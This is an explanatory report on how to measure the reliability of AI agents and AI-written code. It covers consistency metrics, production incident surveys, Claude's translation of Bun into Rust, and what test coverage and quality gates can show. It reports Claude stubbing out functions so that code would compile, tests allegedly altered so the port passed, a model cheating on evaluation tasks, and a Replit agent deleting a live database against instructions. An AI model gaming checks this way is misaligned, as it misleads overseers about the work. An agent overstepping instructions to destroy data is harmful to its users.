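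Agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency, and the difference can be greatest when the average is 50%. The table compares two such agents.

| | Always solves the same half | Solves each task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | 50% | 99.6% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 50% | 0.4% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

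Which agent is better depends on how people use it. If a developer can make eight attempts and reliably recognise a correct one, the second agent is far more useful. If a customer gets one attempt and acts on the answer, the first is safer because its failures are predictable.

The last row uses a formula by Rabanser and colleagues. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this value over all tasks.

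An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. It has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row and a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. At ten tasks a day, an owner who took "90% accurate" to mean "dependable" would probably be disappointed within a day or two.

The formula biases published scores upwards when each task is run only a few times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it averages 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same result by luck. The formula also gives a perfect 1 to an agent that always fails, so a consistency score means little without the success rate.

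### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency as part of a set of twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success rate when tools fail, when data formats change and when somebody rewords the request, each divided by the normal success rate |
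| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

The predictability metrics compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. Suppose two code reviewers are each right 70% of the time. The first states 70% confidence in every review, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which reviews are wrong. The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.875, but its discrimination is perfect because its confidence separates the right reviews from the wrong ones, so a team could send every low-confidence review to a person. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 0.79 for the first reviewer and 0.97 for the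 second.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

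Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

The dimensions changed at different rates. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model could therefore estimate its overall success rate well but still fail to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Most models handled failed tools and altered formats, but several lost accuracy when a request was reworded. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

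Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers think this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails nearly every task scores as more consistent than a better one that succeeds on some attempts. Part of the slow progress may therefore come from models that used to fail consistently and now sometimes succeed.

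Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would be reliable, but they note that current models are far from that point, so reliability still needs to be measured separately. In their formula, accuracy limits how low outcome consistency can be. At an average success rate of 50%, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. At 90% it can't be below 0.64, and at 99% it can't be below 0.96.

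The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety because an average can hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a condition an agent has to meet. The safety score has the same weakness. It is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, so an agent that causes the most severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits the mildest violations in 4%.

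The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. But 26 tasks are too few to show that severe violations are very unlikely. If an agent committed none and behaved the same way on every repeat, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of severe violations would still be about 11% for new tasks of the same kind.

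GPT-4o, a language model, judged which actions broke the rules and how serious the violations were, so its errors affect the safety results. Errors in a benchmark can also distort the other measures. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the rest, such as wrong answer keys. On the full set, an agent that confidently gave a correct answer could appear overconfident if the answer key was wrong.

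The study used one set of agent software for each benchmark, and other software could give different results. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. The researchers warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The robustness ratios compare only totals, so an agent would appear unaffected if rewording made it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

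Rabanser and colleagues describe the twelve metrics as a working way to compare agents while the field lacks an agreed definition of failure and a fixed operational profile. None of the metrics measures how often an agent fails in use. A company can use them to reject an agent that gives different answers to the same customer, but it still has to test the agent on the company's own tasks to estimate how often it will fail at them.

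### The success rate behind a time horizon

The length of task an AI system can be said to handle can depend heavily on the success rate required. METR's time horizon estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the usual 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

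METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of a task's length. Two points determine such a curve, so anyone can extend it to higher success rates. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of almost 11. At 90%, the curve gives a horizon of about 7 minutes, and at 99%, about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is an extrapolation and should not be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks in the suite would keep any model below 99%, and the shape of the curve at that level depends more on the formula than on data.

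A horizon is also based on an average over tasks, so it doesn't show how consistent the model is on any one of them. The estimate can change depending on how the evaluator counts attempts that involved cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The success rate an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person, who can reject a bad result, from agents whose output takes effect immediately. A programmer who reviews every change may save time with a model that succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, as long as failures are quick to spot. An unattended agent with an 80% success rate on every task would complete eight tasks in a row only 17% of the time.

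## What production records show about AI-written code

Once AI-written code is in use, a company can count real failures instead of estimating them from tests. To compare the reliability of AI-written and human-written code, it needs four things:

- a count of failures, with the same definition of failure throughout;
- a denominator, such as the number of changes, running hours or requests;
- a way to tell which failures AI-written code caused;
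- a comparison group, such as changes that people wrote in the same period.

Suppose a team releases 1,000 changes a year and 2% of them cause an incident. The team then starts using AI and releases 2,000 changes a year, of which 2% still cause an incident. Incidents rise from 20 a year to 40, although each change is as reliable as before. Users may be worse off because the service fails twice as often. The incident rate per change is the better measure of the code, and the rate per month or per request is the better measure of the service.

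Detecting a small difference also requires many changes. The team would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Surveys of incidents

Most of the widely quoted figures come from surveys of managers. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, commissioned a survey of 200 US technology managers and executives in 2026. According to Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*, 94% rated AI-generated code better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more incidents once the code was in use. In the previous six months, 82% had experienced at least one production failure tied to AI-generated code.

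The 82% figure doesn't account for how many AI-written changes each company made. A company that makes more changes is more likely to have at least one failure, even if each change is equally reliable. If every company made the same number of AI-written changes and failures were independent, very different failure rates per change could produce the same survey result, depending on that number.

| AI-written changes per company in six months | Failure rate per change that gives 82% |
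|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.017% |

In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% is the share of respondents who reported more incidents, so a manager whose company went from 20 incidents to 21 counts the same as one whose company went from 20 to 200. The report puts this figure under the heading "78% more incidents", so a reader could easily mistake it for the size of the increase.

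Even if incidents increased at most of these companies, the code may not be the reason. The companies may have released more changes. They may also have checked them less, since 62% of respondents said their teams often trust AI-generated code enough to release it without checking every line. Or they may have noticed more incidents because they had better monitoring, since 78% said their teams routinely ask AI tools to add logs and other monitoring to the code.

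High ratings at review followed by later incidents suggest that reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to reliability. The survey can't be used to test this, because only about 12 of the 200 respondents didn't rate AI code highly, too few to compare with the rest. The ratings are also general opinions, not records of how reviewers judged the changes that later failed.

One claim from the New Relic study does compare AI with people. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as peer-reviewed human-written code, but doesn't explain how this was measured. If this compares total issues, the difference may only reflect how much code AI writes. Two thirds of respondents said that AI generates or substantially rewrites 51% to 75% of their organisation's weekly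 code. At a company where AI wrote 63% of the code, AI-written code would have 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code even if the two were equally reliable.

Other sellers of development tools have published similar figures. Undo, a debugging company, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the trade publication LeadDev, reports that 81% of them had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Qodo, which sells tools for checking code, gives a figure of 89% in *The AI Coding Paradox*, based on a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders.

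The agreement between 81%, 82% and 89% is weak corroboration, because most large companies that use AI heavily would probably answer yes to such a question. In the Undo survey, 93% of respondents said that an AI hallucination had led somebody to misdiagnose the cause of a problem, so some of the incidents they linked to AI tools may have had other causes. The Undo report recommends measuring defect rates and the time it takes to resolve a problem.

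Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) comes closer to the question of whether pre-release checks predict failures. The 200 surveyed leaders, all responsible for running software, estimated that 43% of AI-generated code still needed manual debugging in production after passing quality checks. The headline figure doesn't specify whether it refers to lines, changes or whole features, and there is no equivalent figure for human-written code. Lightrun sells tools for debugging software in production.

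### A company that doubled its output

Company records can provide counts that surveys lack. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

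The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

He and colleagues also compared how each developer's results changed after adopting AI with how results changed over the same months for coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. The study of Cursor compared projects in much the same way. Adoption had no clear effect on the merge rate or the share of reverts. Because this design has a comparison group and a denominator, it supports the claim that quality didn't collapse much better than the surveys do. But reverts are only a rough measure of failures, since a team may fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, or may not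 notice the fault at all.

At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer had grown to 1.8 times their earlier level, reverts to 1.4 times and bug fixes to 2.6 times. The share of pull requests that were reverts therefore fell by about 22%, while the share that were bug fixes rose by about 44%. The extra fixes could mean that AI-written code had more bugs or that developers finally had time to fix old ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The researchers also identified bug fixes partly from their titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, and this may have affected the count.

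Researchers tried to connect bug fixes to the changes that made them necessary. In the 14 days after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is weak evidence because it doesn't show whether the fix touched the same code, and it misses fixes by anyone else.

The study also reports that AI-labelled pull requests were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. This figure doesn't show whether the company later undid AI-written changes less often.

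Human review became less common during the study, which made the merge rate weaker evidence of quality in 2026 than in 2024. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Maintainers in METR's study read patches that had passed their tests and rejected many of them.

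He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories.

Having had at least one failure also means little for a company of this size, which averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. If only one in 50,000 caused a production failure, the company would still have a 57% chance of at least one failure in six months.

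### Delivery stability in Google's surveys

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software developers every year about how fast and how reliably their teams deliver software. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on responses collected in June and July 2025. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports nearly 5,000 respondents. TechTarget's *Google DORA* explains that DORA uses "instability" to mean poor quality and reliability of releases. One of DORA's standard measures is the change failure rate, the share of releases that need urgent repair. Unlike a count of incidents, this rate accounts for the number of releases.

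The 2024 survey linked AI adoption to lower throughput and greater instability. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was linked to higher throughput but still had "a negative relationship with software delivery stability" (Google Cloud, 2025). Google Cloud's explanation is that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, so more changes lead to more instability where automated testing and feedback are poor. The failure rate stayed at 2% in the example of 1,000 and 2,000 changes, but it would rise if the extra changes overwhelmed the people and systems that check them.

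RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher code quality but also higher instability. This bears directly on whether code quality is evidence of reliability, because people's opinion of their code rose with AI use while the stability of their releases fell. Code that reads well may fail when it interacts with other systems, or teams may produce so much of this better code that they test it less.

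However, these are self-reports from a single point in time, not measured code-quality scores or incident logs. Unstable software may also have led teams to turn to AI for help. The estimate RedMonk quotes compares people who use AI more with people who use it less, although Lightrun's report cites DORA's research as showing that "code instability is up almost 10%", which sounds like a change over time.

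Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering work, used activity records rather than opinions and found that AI assistant use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, while organisation-wide delivery metrics stayed flat. Like the result from He and colleagues, this suggests that the number of changes can nearly double without a matching change in delivery performance. Both the DORA and Faros data predate the models that led to most of the growth in AI-written pull requests at He's company.

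None of these surveys and studies links the coverage, warnings and test results of individual AI-written changes to whether each change later caused an incident. Nagappan and colleagues made a similar link for human-written code at Microsoft. To make this link for AI-written code, a company would have to record each change's author, size and scores when it was merged, and later trace incidents back to changes. It could then check whether changes with better scores caused fewer incidents than other changes of the same size.

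Test pass rates would be hard to study with production records. If a company merges only changes that pass every test, all the changes in its records have a pass rate of 100%, so the rate can't distinguish those that later failed in production from those that didn't. Coverage and warnings vary more among merged changes, so they would be easier to study.

### Bun's translation into Rust

A single project can show in more detail how faults get past a strong test suite. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, Claude translated its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the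 result.

The translation could be tested unusually well. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Most of the expected results came from an existing product, so the model was not simply writing tests to match its own mistakes.

But passing the tests was also Claude's goal. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in loops, fixing failures until every test passed on every platform, and Sumner merged the code only then. The final pass rate would have been 100% however many faults the tests missed. Earlier, when its task was to make the code compile, Claude had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs (placeholders that don't do the real work), and Sumner had to tell the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

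Critics objected that the project had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to heise's *AI Porting*. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which is compatible with some having been changed. A changed test isn't necessarily weaker. For example, one test expected an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory and could read the data. Each change would need its own review to determine whether it weakened the test.

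By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the translation introduced. Sumner explains four of them.

| Mistake in the translation | Effect on users |
|---|---|
| A necessary step sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| A library function crashed on an odd number of bytes, where the old code ignored the last one | Bun crashed when reading some text |
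| A size setting had a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048 | Bun crashed in projects with a very large number of file names |
| The code for coloured text also altered the text around it | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the first example, the Rust code worked in debug builds, which developers use for testing, because the check was still there. Coverage measured in a debug build would count the line as tested even though the released program doesn't contain it. Python has the same problem, because it removes `assert` statements when run with the `-O` option.

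The third fault affected only large projects. The temporary value lowered the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but a test with a small project would pass. This is why the operational profile matters even when a suite has more than a million checks.

The faults reached users at different times. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) independently found signs of the unreleased Rust version in his copy of Claude Code. The Rust version also appeared as a preview, and Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported that users were already describing bugs that the Zig version didn't have. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August.

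Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 more issues on 4 September (Bun, 2026), and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 on 10 October. These totals also include older problems and missing features, so they are not counts of faults in the translation. Version 1.4.1, for instance, implemented a password-hashing function that had previously only returned an error.

In July, Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed. The 19 regressions are only those that people had found by then, and neither count measures how often users encounter the bugs, so comparing the two doesn't establish that the translation was a clear improvement.

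Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, made a more useful comparison by running the same script on both versions. The Zig version used more and more memory, passing 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions. The Rust version stayed at or below about 118 MiB for 4,096 repetitions. Prisma also found that the Rust version recovered from a pause that had frozen database connections in earlier versions. These results are direct evidence that two failures became less likely, but they don't give a failure rate for Bun as a whole.

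### Deciding what caused a failure

The Bun translation also shows why failures are difficult to attribute. The old Zig code mistakenly tried to use a position just past the end of a list. Claude copied the mistake, and the temporary size setting made it much easier to trigger. An investigator could blame the original code for the mistake or the translation for exposing it, and that choice affects the count of failures "caused by AI".

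An agent can also cause a failure without writing any faulty code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. Test coverage or a code-quality score for the application it had been building would not have measured the risk of such unauthorized actions. To track that risk, a company needs to record the agent's actions and calculate failures per task rather than per code change.

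People may also disagree about whether AI caused an incident. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in an interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December. Amazon denied that AI was to blame and attributed the interruption to a user's mistake in setting access permissions. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then do damage with it. Two investigators could get different failure rates from the same records if one counted every incident in which an AI tool took the harmful action and the other counted only those that a person with the same access would probably have avoided.

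Labels on code changes don't solve this problem, because they record who wrote a change, not why it failed. They also become less useful as AI writes more of the code. When about 90% of pull requests have an AI label, as at He's company, the rest are too few and probably too unusual to be a fair comparison group. To find out whether AI has made its software less reliable, a company therefore needs failure records from before it adopted AI, collected with the same definitions and similar monitoring.

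## How much weight internal metrics can carry in a case for reliability

A company without failure records must often decide from test results, coverage and analyser warnings alone whether to release a change. It can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a good score should raise its confidence.

### What a good score adds

The weight of a score as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

P(score if the system is reliable) / P(score if it is not).

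The odds after seeing the score equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose half of an agent's solutions are right, so the odds are even, and the tests pass 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The ratio for a pass is 9.5, so the odds that a passing solution is right are 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The table compares these tests with two weaker sets, also starting from even odds.

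| Right solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Chance that a solution is right after a pass | Chance that it is right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | No solution fails |

The second row could describe the same tests after a developer has trained the agent to pass them. A pass adds no evidence of reliability in the third row, which could describe tests without assertions.

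The chance that a passing solution is correct also depends on how often the agent solves tasks. With the tests in the first row, that chance is 51% for an agent that solves one task in ten and 99% for an agent that solves nine in ten.

When a team tests reliability directly, it can calculate the likelihood ratio from the failure rates it wants to tell apart. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks completes 100 independent tasks without a failure 37% of the time, and one that fails on 5% does so 0.6% of the time. A run of 100 tasks without a failure therefore favours the 1% failure rate over the 5% rate by about 62 to 1.

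We need to know how often reliable and unreliable software get a given coverage or code-quality score to judge how strongly that score supports a claim of reliability. Suppose a company's records show that 80% of harmless changes had high coverage, as did 70% of the changes that later caused an incident. High coverage is then 1.14 times as common among harmless changes. If 2% of all changes cause incidents, the risk is 1.8% for a change with high coverage and 3% for one with low coverage. None of the production studies of AI-written code includes such records.

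### Why a bad score can be more informative

In the second row of the table, a pass raises the probability that a solution is right from 50% to only 61%, because most wrong solutions also pass. A fail lowers it to 11%, because only 5% of right solutions fail and wrong solutions are eight times as likely to fail.

Optimisation tends to make low scores even more informative relative to high ones. A system optimised to score well may find ways to make wrong solutions pass, but it gains nothing by making right solutions fail. A low score can therefore remain a useful warning long after a high one has stopped being reassuring. Low coverage is informative in the same way, because a line that no test runs is certainly untested.

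A bad score is weaker evidence when the metric often penalises good work. Datacurve estimated that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions. With the error rates it estimated, failing the tests would lower the probability that a solution is correct from 50% to 21%. Analyser warnings can be even weaker evidence because many concern style, so a team that blocks every change with a warning may reject a lot of sound code.

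### How aviation uses coverage

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires test coverage but doesn't treat it as a measure of reliability. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes following the standard as one acceptable way to show compliance with the agency's rules. The standard assigns software a level based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarises the coverage required at each level.

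| Level | Coverage required |
|---|---|
| E (no effect on safety) | None |
| D | Every requirement |
| C | Level D, plus every statement |
| B | Level C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| A (possibly catastrophic) | Level B, plus MC/DC |

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has been tested, and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning for the previous edition, which had the same levels. Code that the tests didn't run may need another test, or it may do something that no requirement calls for. Coverage analysis can find such unintended functions, which tests based on requirements can miss.

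The tutorial also quotes official guidance under which code counts as exercised only if somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement it implements. This condition is stricter than the one most coverage tools use. A test that an agent wrote by copying the program's output would not meet it, even if the test ran every line. The same coverage figure is therefore much stronger evidence in an aviation project than in one where an agent wrote the tests from the code.

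The tutorial gives two ways to write code that detects a red traffic light, shown here in Python.

```python
red_on = red_light
red_on = not green_light and not yellow_light
```

The two versions give the same answer whenever exactly one light is on. Two tests, one with the red light on and one with the green light on, fully cover the first version. For the second, MC/DC also requires a test with the yellow light on. A tester who has seen only the requirement wouldn't know that the extra test is needed, so the coverage report is useful.

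But if a power cut turns off all three lights, the second version wrongly reports red. MC/DC doesn't require a test of this case, because the test with the red light on already has the green and yellow lights off. A tester would need a requirement about power cuts to think of it, and full coverage can't make up for a missing requirement. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C and observes that it relies heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process.

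The standard also explicitly avoids converting its levels into failure rates, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that developing software to a given level doesn't imply any particular rate. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, quotes the standard's view that methods for predicting reliability from measures such as software structure "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

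### Other standards and the law on AI

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows more use of failure counts. An annex lists the operating history that existing software needs to support each of the standard's four safety levels. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, 95% confidence requires about 300 demands without a failure at the lowest level and 300,000 at the highest. These figures match the 3/*n* bound. For a system in continuous use, the highest level requires 3 billion hours.

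The annex is informative, so following it isn't mandatory. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* objects to this kind of calculation because a program's chance of failing can change between runs. But even if we accept the annex's calculation, neither high coverage nor a good code-quality score can replace the operating history.

Requirements specific to AI are less numerical. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics they used. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts ISO's general quality model to AI and adds robustness as a part of reliability.

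Neither text sets a minimum test coverage or code-quality score. A provider could use coverage to support a claim about the software around a model. But accuracy and consistency are properties of the system's behaviour, so evidence for them has to come from running the system.

### The strongest case for internal metrics

Internal metrics can reveal problems that years of successful use would not. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. If the program has a separate branch for leap days, a coverage report would show on the first day that no test had run it. Coverage wouldn't reveal the problem if the programmer forgot leap days altogether.

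Tests added to raise coverage can also find serious faults. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests needed for MC/DC found important errors that functional testing had missed. The benefit came from the new tests and somebody checking their results.

Measuring coverage is cheap, but reaching a demanding target may be expensive. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, 74% of respondents described the cost of meeting the MC/DC requirement as substantial or nearly prohibitive. But Dupuy and Leveson found that meeting it was not significantly more expensive than reaching lower levels of coverage. Either way, the cost comes before release, when a fault is less likely to have harmed anyone.

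Littlewood and Strigini (2014) make a more theoretical argument about how internal evidence can combine with testing. They note that failures happen when software runs, while most assurance work examines requirements, specifications and code without running anything. They describe the link between this work and failures as indirect, because the work gives confidence that faults are rare, which in turn suggests that failures are unlikely.

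A simplified calculation shows how much this could add. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a failure in its intended use, and suppose that a faulty program would fail on one task in 1,000. The chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.999ⁿ.

If *p* is 50% before testing, 1,000 clean runs raise it to 73%. The chance of another 10,000 clean runs is then also about 73%, compared with 9% under the earlier formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the program.

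The difference comes almost entirely from the initial 50%, which no coverage figure can justify by itself. Justifying it would take a convincing argument that the requirements are right, that the code implements them, and that the tests check that it does. Such an argument may be possible for a short permission check, including one that an AI wrote. It is much less plausible for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because hardly anyone would give it a substantial chance of never being wrong.

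### Evidence that shares a source

Several good scores make a strong case only if they provide separate information. Suppose a solution passes tests with the rates in the first row of the earlier table and then goes to a reviewer who approves 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a right solution as a wrong one. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes, multiplying 4.5 by the tests' ratio of 9.5 gives about 43, which raises a 50% chance that the solution is right to 98%.

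Now suppose the reviewer is the model that wrote both the code and the tests. It may approve 80% of the wrong solutions that pass the tests, because the misunderstanding that produced the fault also makes the faulty code look right. If it approves 90% of right solutions, its approval multiplies the odds that a solution is right by only 90/80, or 1.13. This raises the probability from 90% with the tests alone to 91%.

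Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model generates a change and another approves it. For risky changes, he suggests using different kinds of evidence, including tests written by people, static analysis, review by the code's owners and a canary release, which exposes a small share of users to the change first. The canary release is especially valuable because it measures failures in real use.

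Static analysis by a separate tool also doesn't rely on the model's opinion of its own work, but it is less independent if the agent has already revised its code to remove the tool's warnings.

Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem either. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent that contributes no new information only reprocesses what the others had, and may lose details.

An older experiment shows that partly dependent evidence can still be useful. Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same requirements, and the programs still failed together more often than expected. Hatton later used their data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions would be 5 to 9 times as reliable as one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, which describes both results, cautions that separate versions offer no protection against a mistake in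 the requirements they share. A second model might therefore catch some of the first one's coding errors, but both could implement the wrong discount rule if they worked from the same mistaken description.

### A gate that passed on checks it never ran

Even a well-chosen metric is useless if the measurement doesn't work. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that decided whether a new version of a monitoring system could be released. The gate tested rules for detecting conditions in stored sensor readings. Two checks were supposed to confirm that the rules didn't raise false alarms, and eight others tested consistency.

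In one run, a database wasn't ready, so the checks that needed it produced no result. The gate passed the release in 48 seconds, although only six of the consistency checks and neither of the false-alarm checks had run. The simplified function below makes the same mistake.

```python
def gate(results):   # True, False, or None if a check didn't run
    violations = [r for r in results if r is False]
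    return "fail" if violations else "pass"
```

If no check runs, the function finds no violations and returns "pass". Two tests, one with a failed check and one with only successful checks, would give the function full coverage without exposing this fault. The gate's short running time may even have looked like a good sign, but the gate finished quickly because it had skipped work.

The builds kept passing for about two weeks. Jeon then changed the gate to compare the number of checks that had run with the number that should have run, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed. Of the eleven tests written for the new decision rule, six failed on the old code, all because the old gate gave a pass when it shouldn't have.

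The repair didn't check whether the rules detected what they were supposed to. Separate work found that one detector was triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped working, the repaired gate would still have passed, because the check would still have run.

Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input for which no check runs. Reading the code may not be enough, since Jeon had read one of his own checkers several times without noticing that it had the same fault, and found it only by running the program. Other people can't inspect the original system, and Jeon didn't record how many systems he examined without finding a problem, so the paper doesn't show how common such gates are.

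In aviation, DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out formal procedures for qualifying the tools that developers rely on. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues discusses qualification for coverage tools in particular. Most software teams don't need that level of rigour, but they can insert a known fault and check that the gate blocks it.

### What each claim needs

The table lists claims that developers may make, the metric usually cited for each and the further evidence needed to support it.

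| Claim | Metric usually cited | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests will catch mistakes in later changes | Test coverage | A high mutation score, and expected values that somebody worked out from the requirements |
| An AI-written change is correct | Test pass rate | Held-out tests based on the requirements, and review by somebody who didn't write the change |
| The code is secure | Few analyser warnings | Attacks on the running program, and a review of who can access what |
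| The code will be safe to change | Code-quality score | Records of how often later changes to similar code caused failures |
| A model answers customers correctly | Benchmark accuracy | Correctly graded answers to a random sample of real requests, repeated when the model or its use changes |
| An agent stays within its authority | Test coverage of the permission checks | Evidence that every action goes through those checks, and records of what the agent tried to do |
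| A system fails on fewer than one task in 1,000 | Coverage and pass rate | About 3,000 independent tasks from the operational profile without a failure, and an oracle that would detect one |
| AI-written code is as reliable as human-written code | Ratings at review | Failure rates per change for comparable work, with the same definition of failure |
| A release is safe because every check passed | A passing quality gate | The number of checks that ran and should have run, and proof that the gate blocks a known fault |
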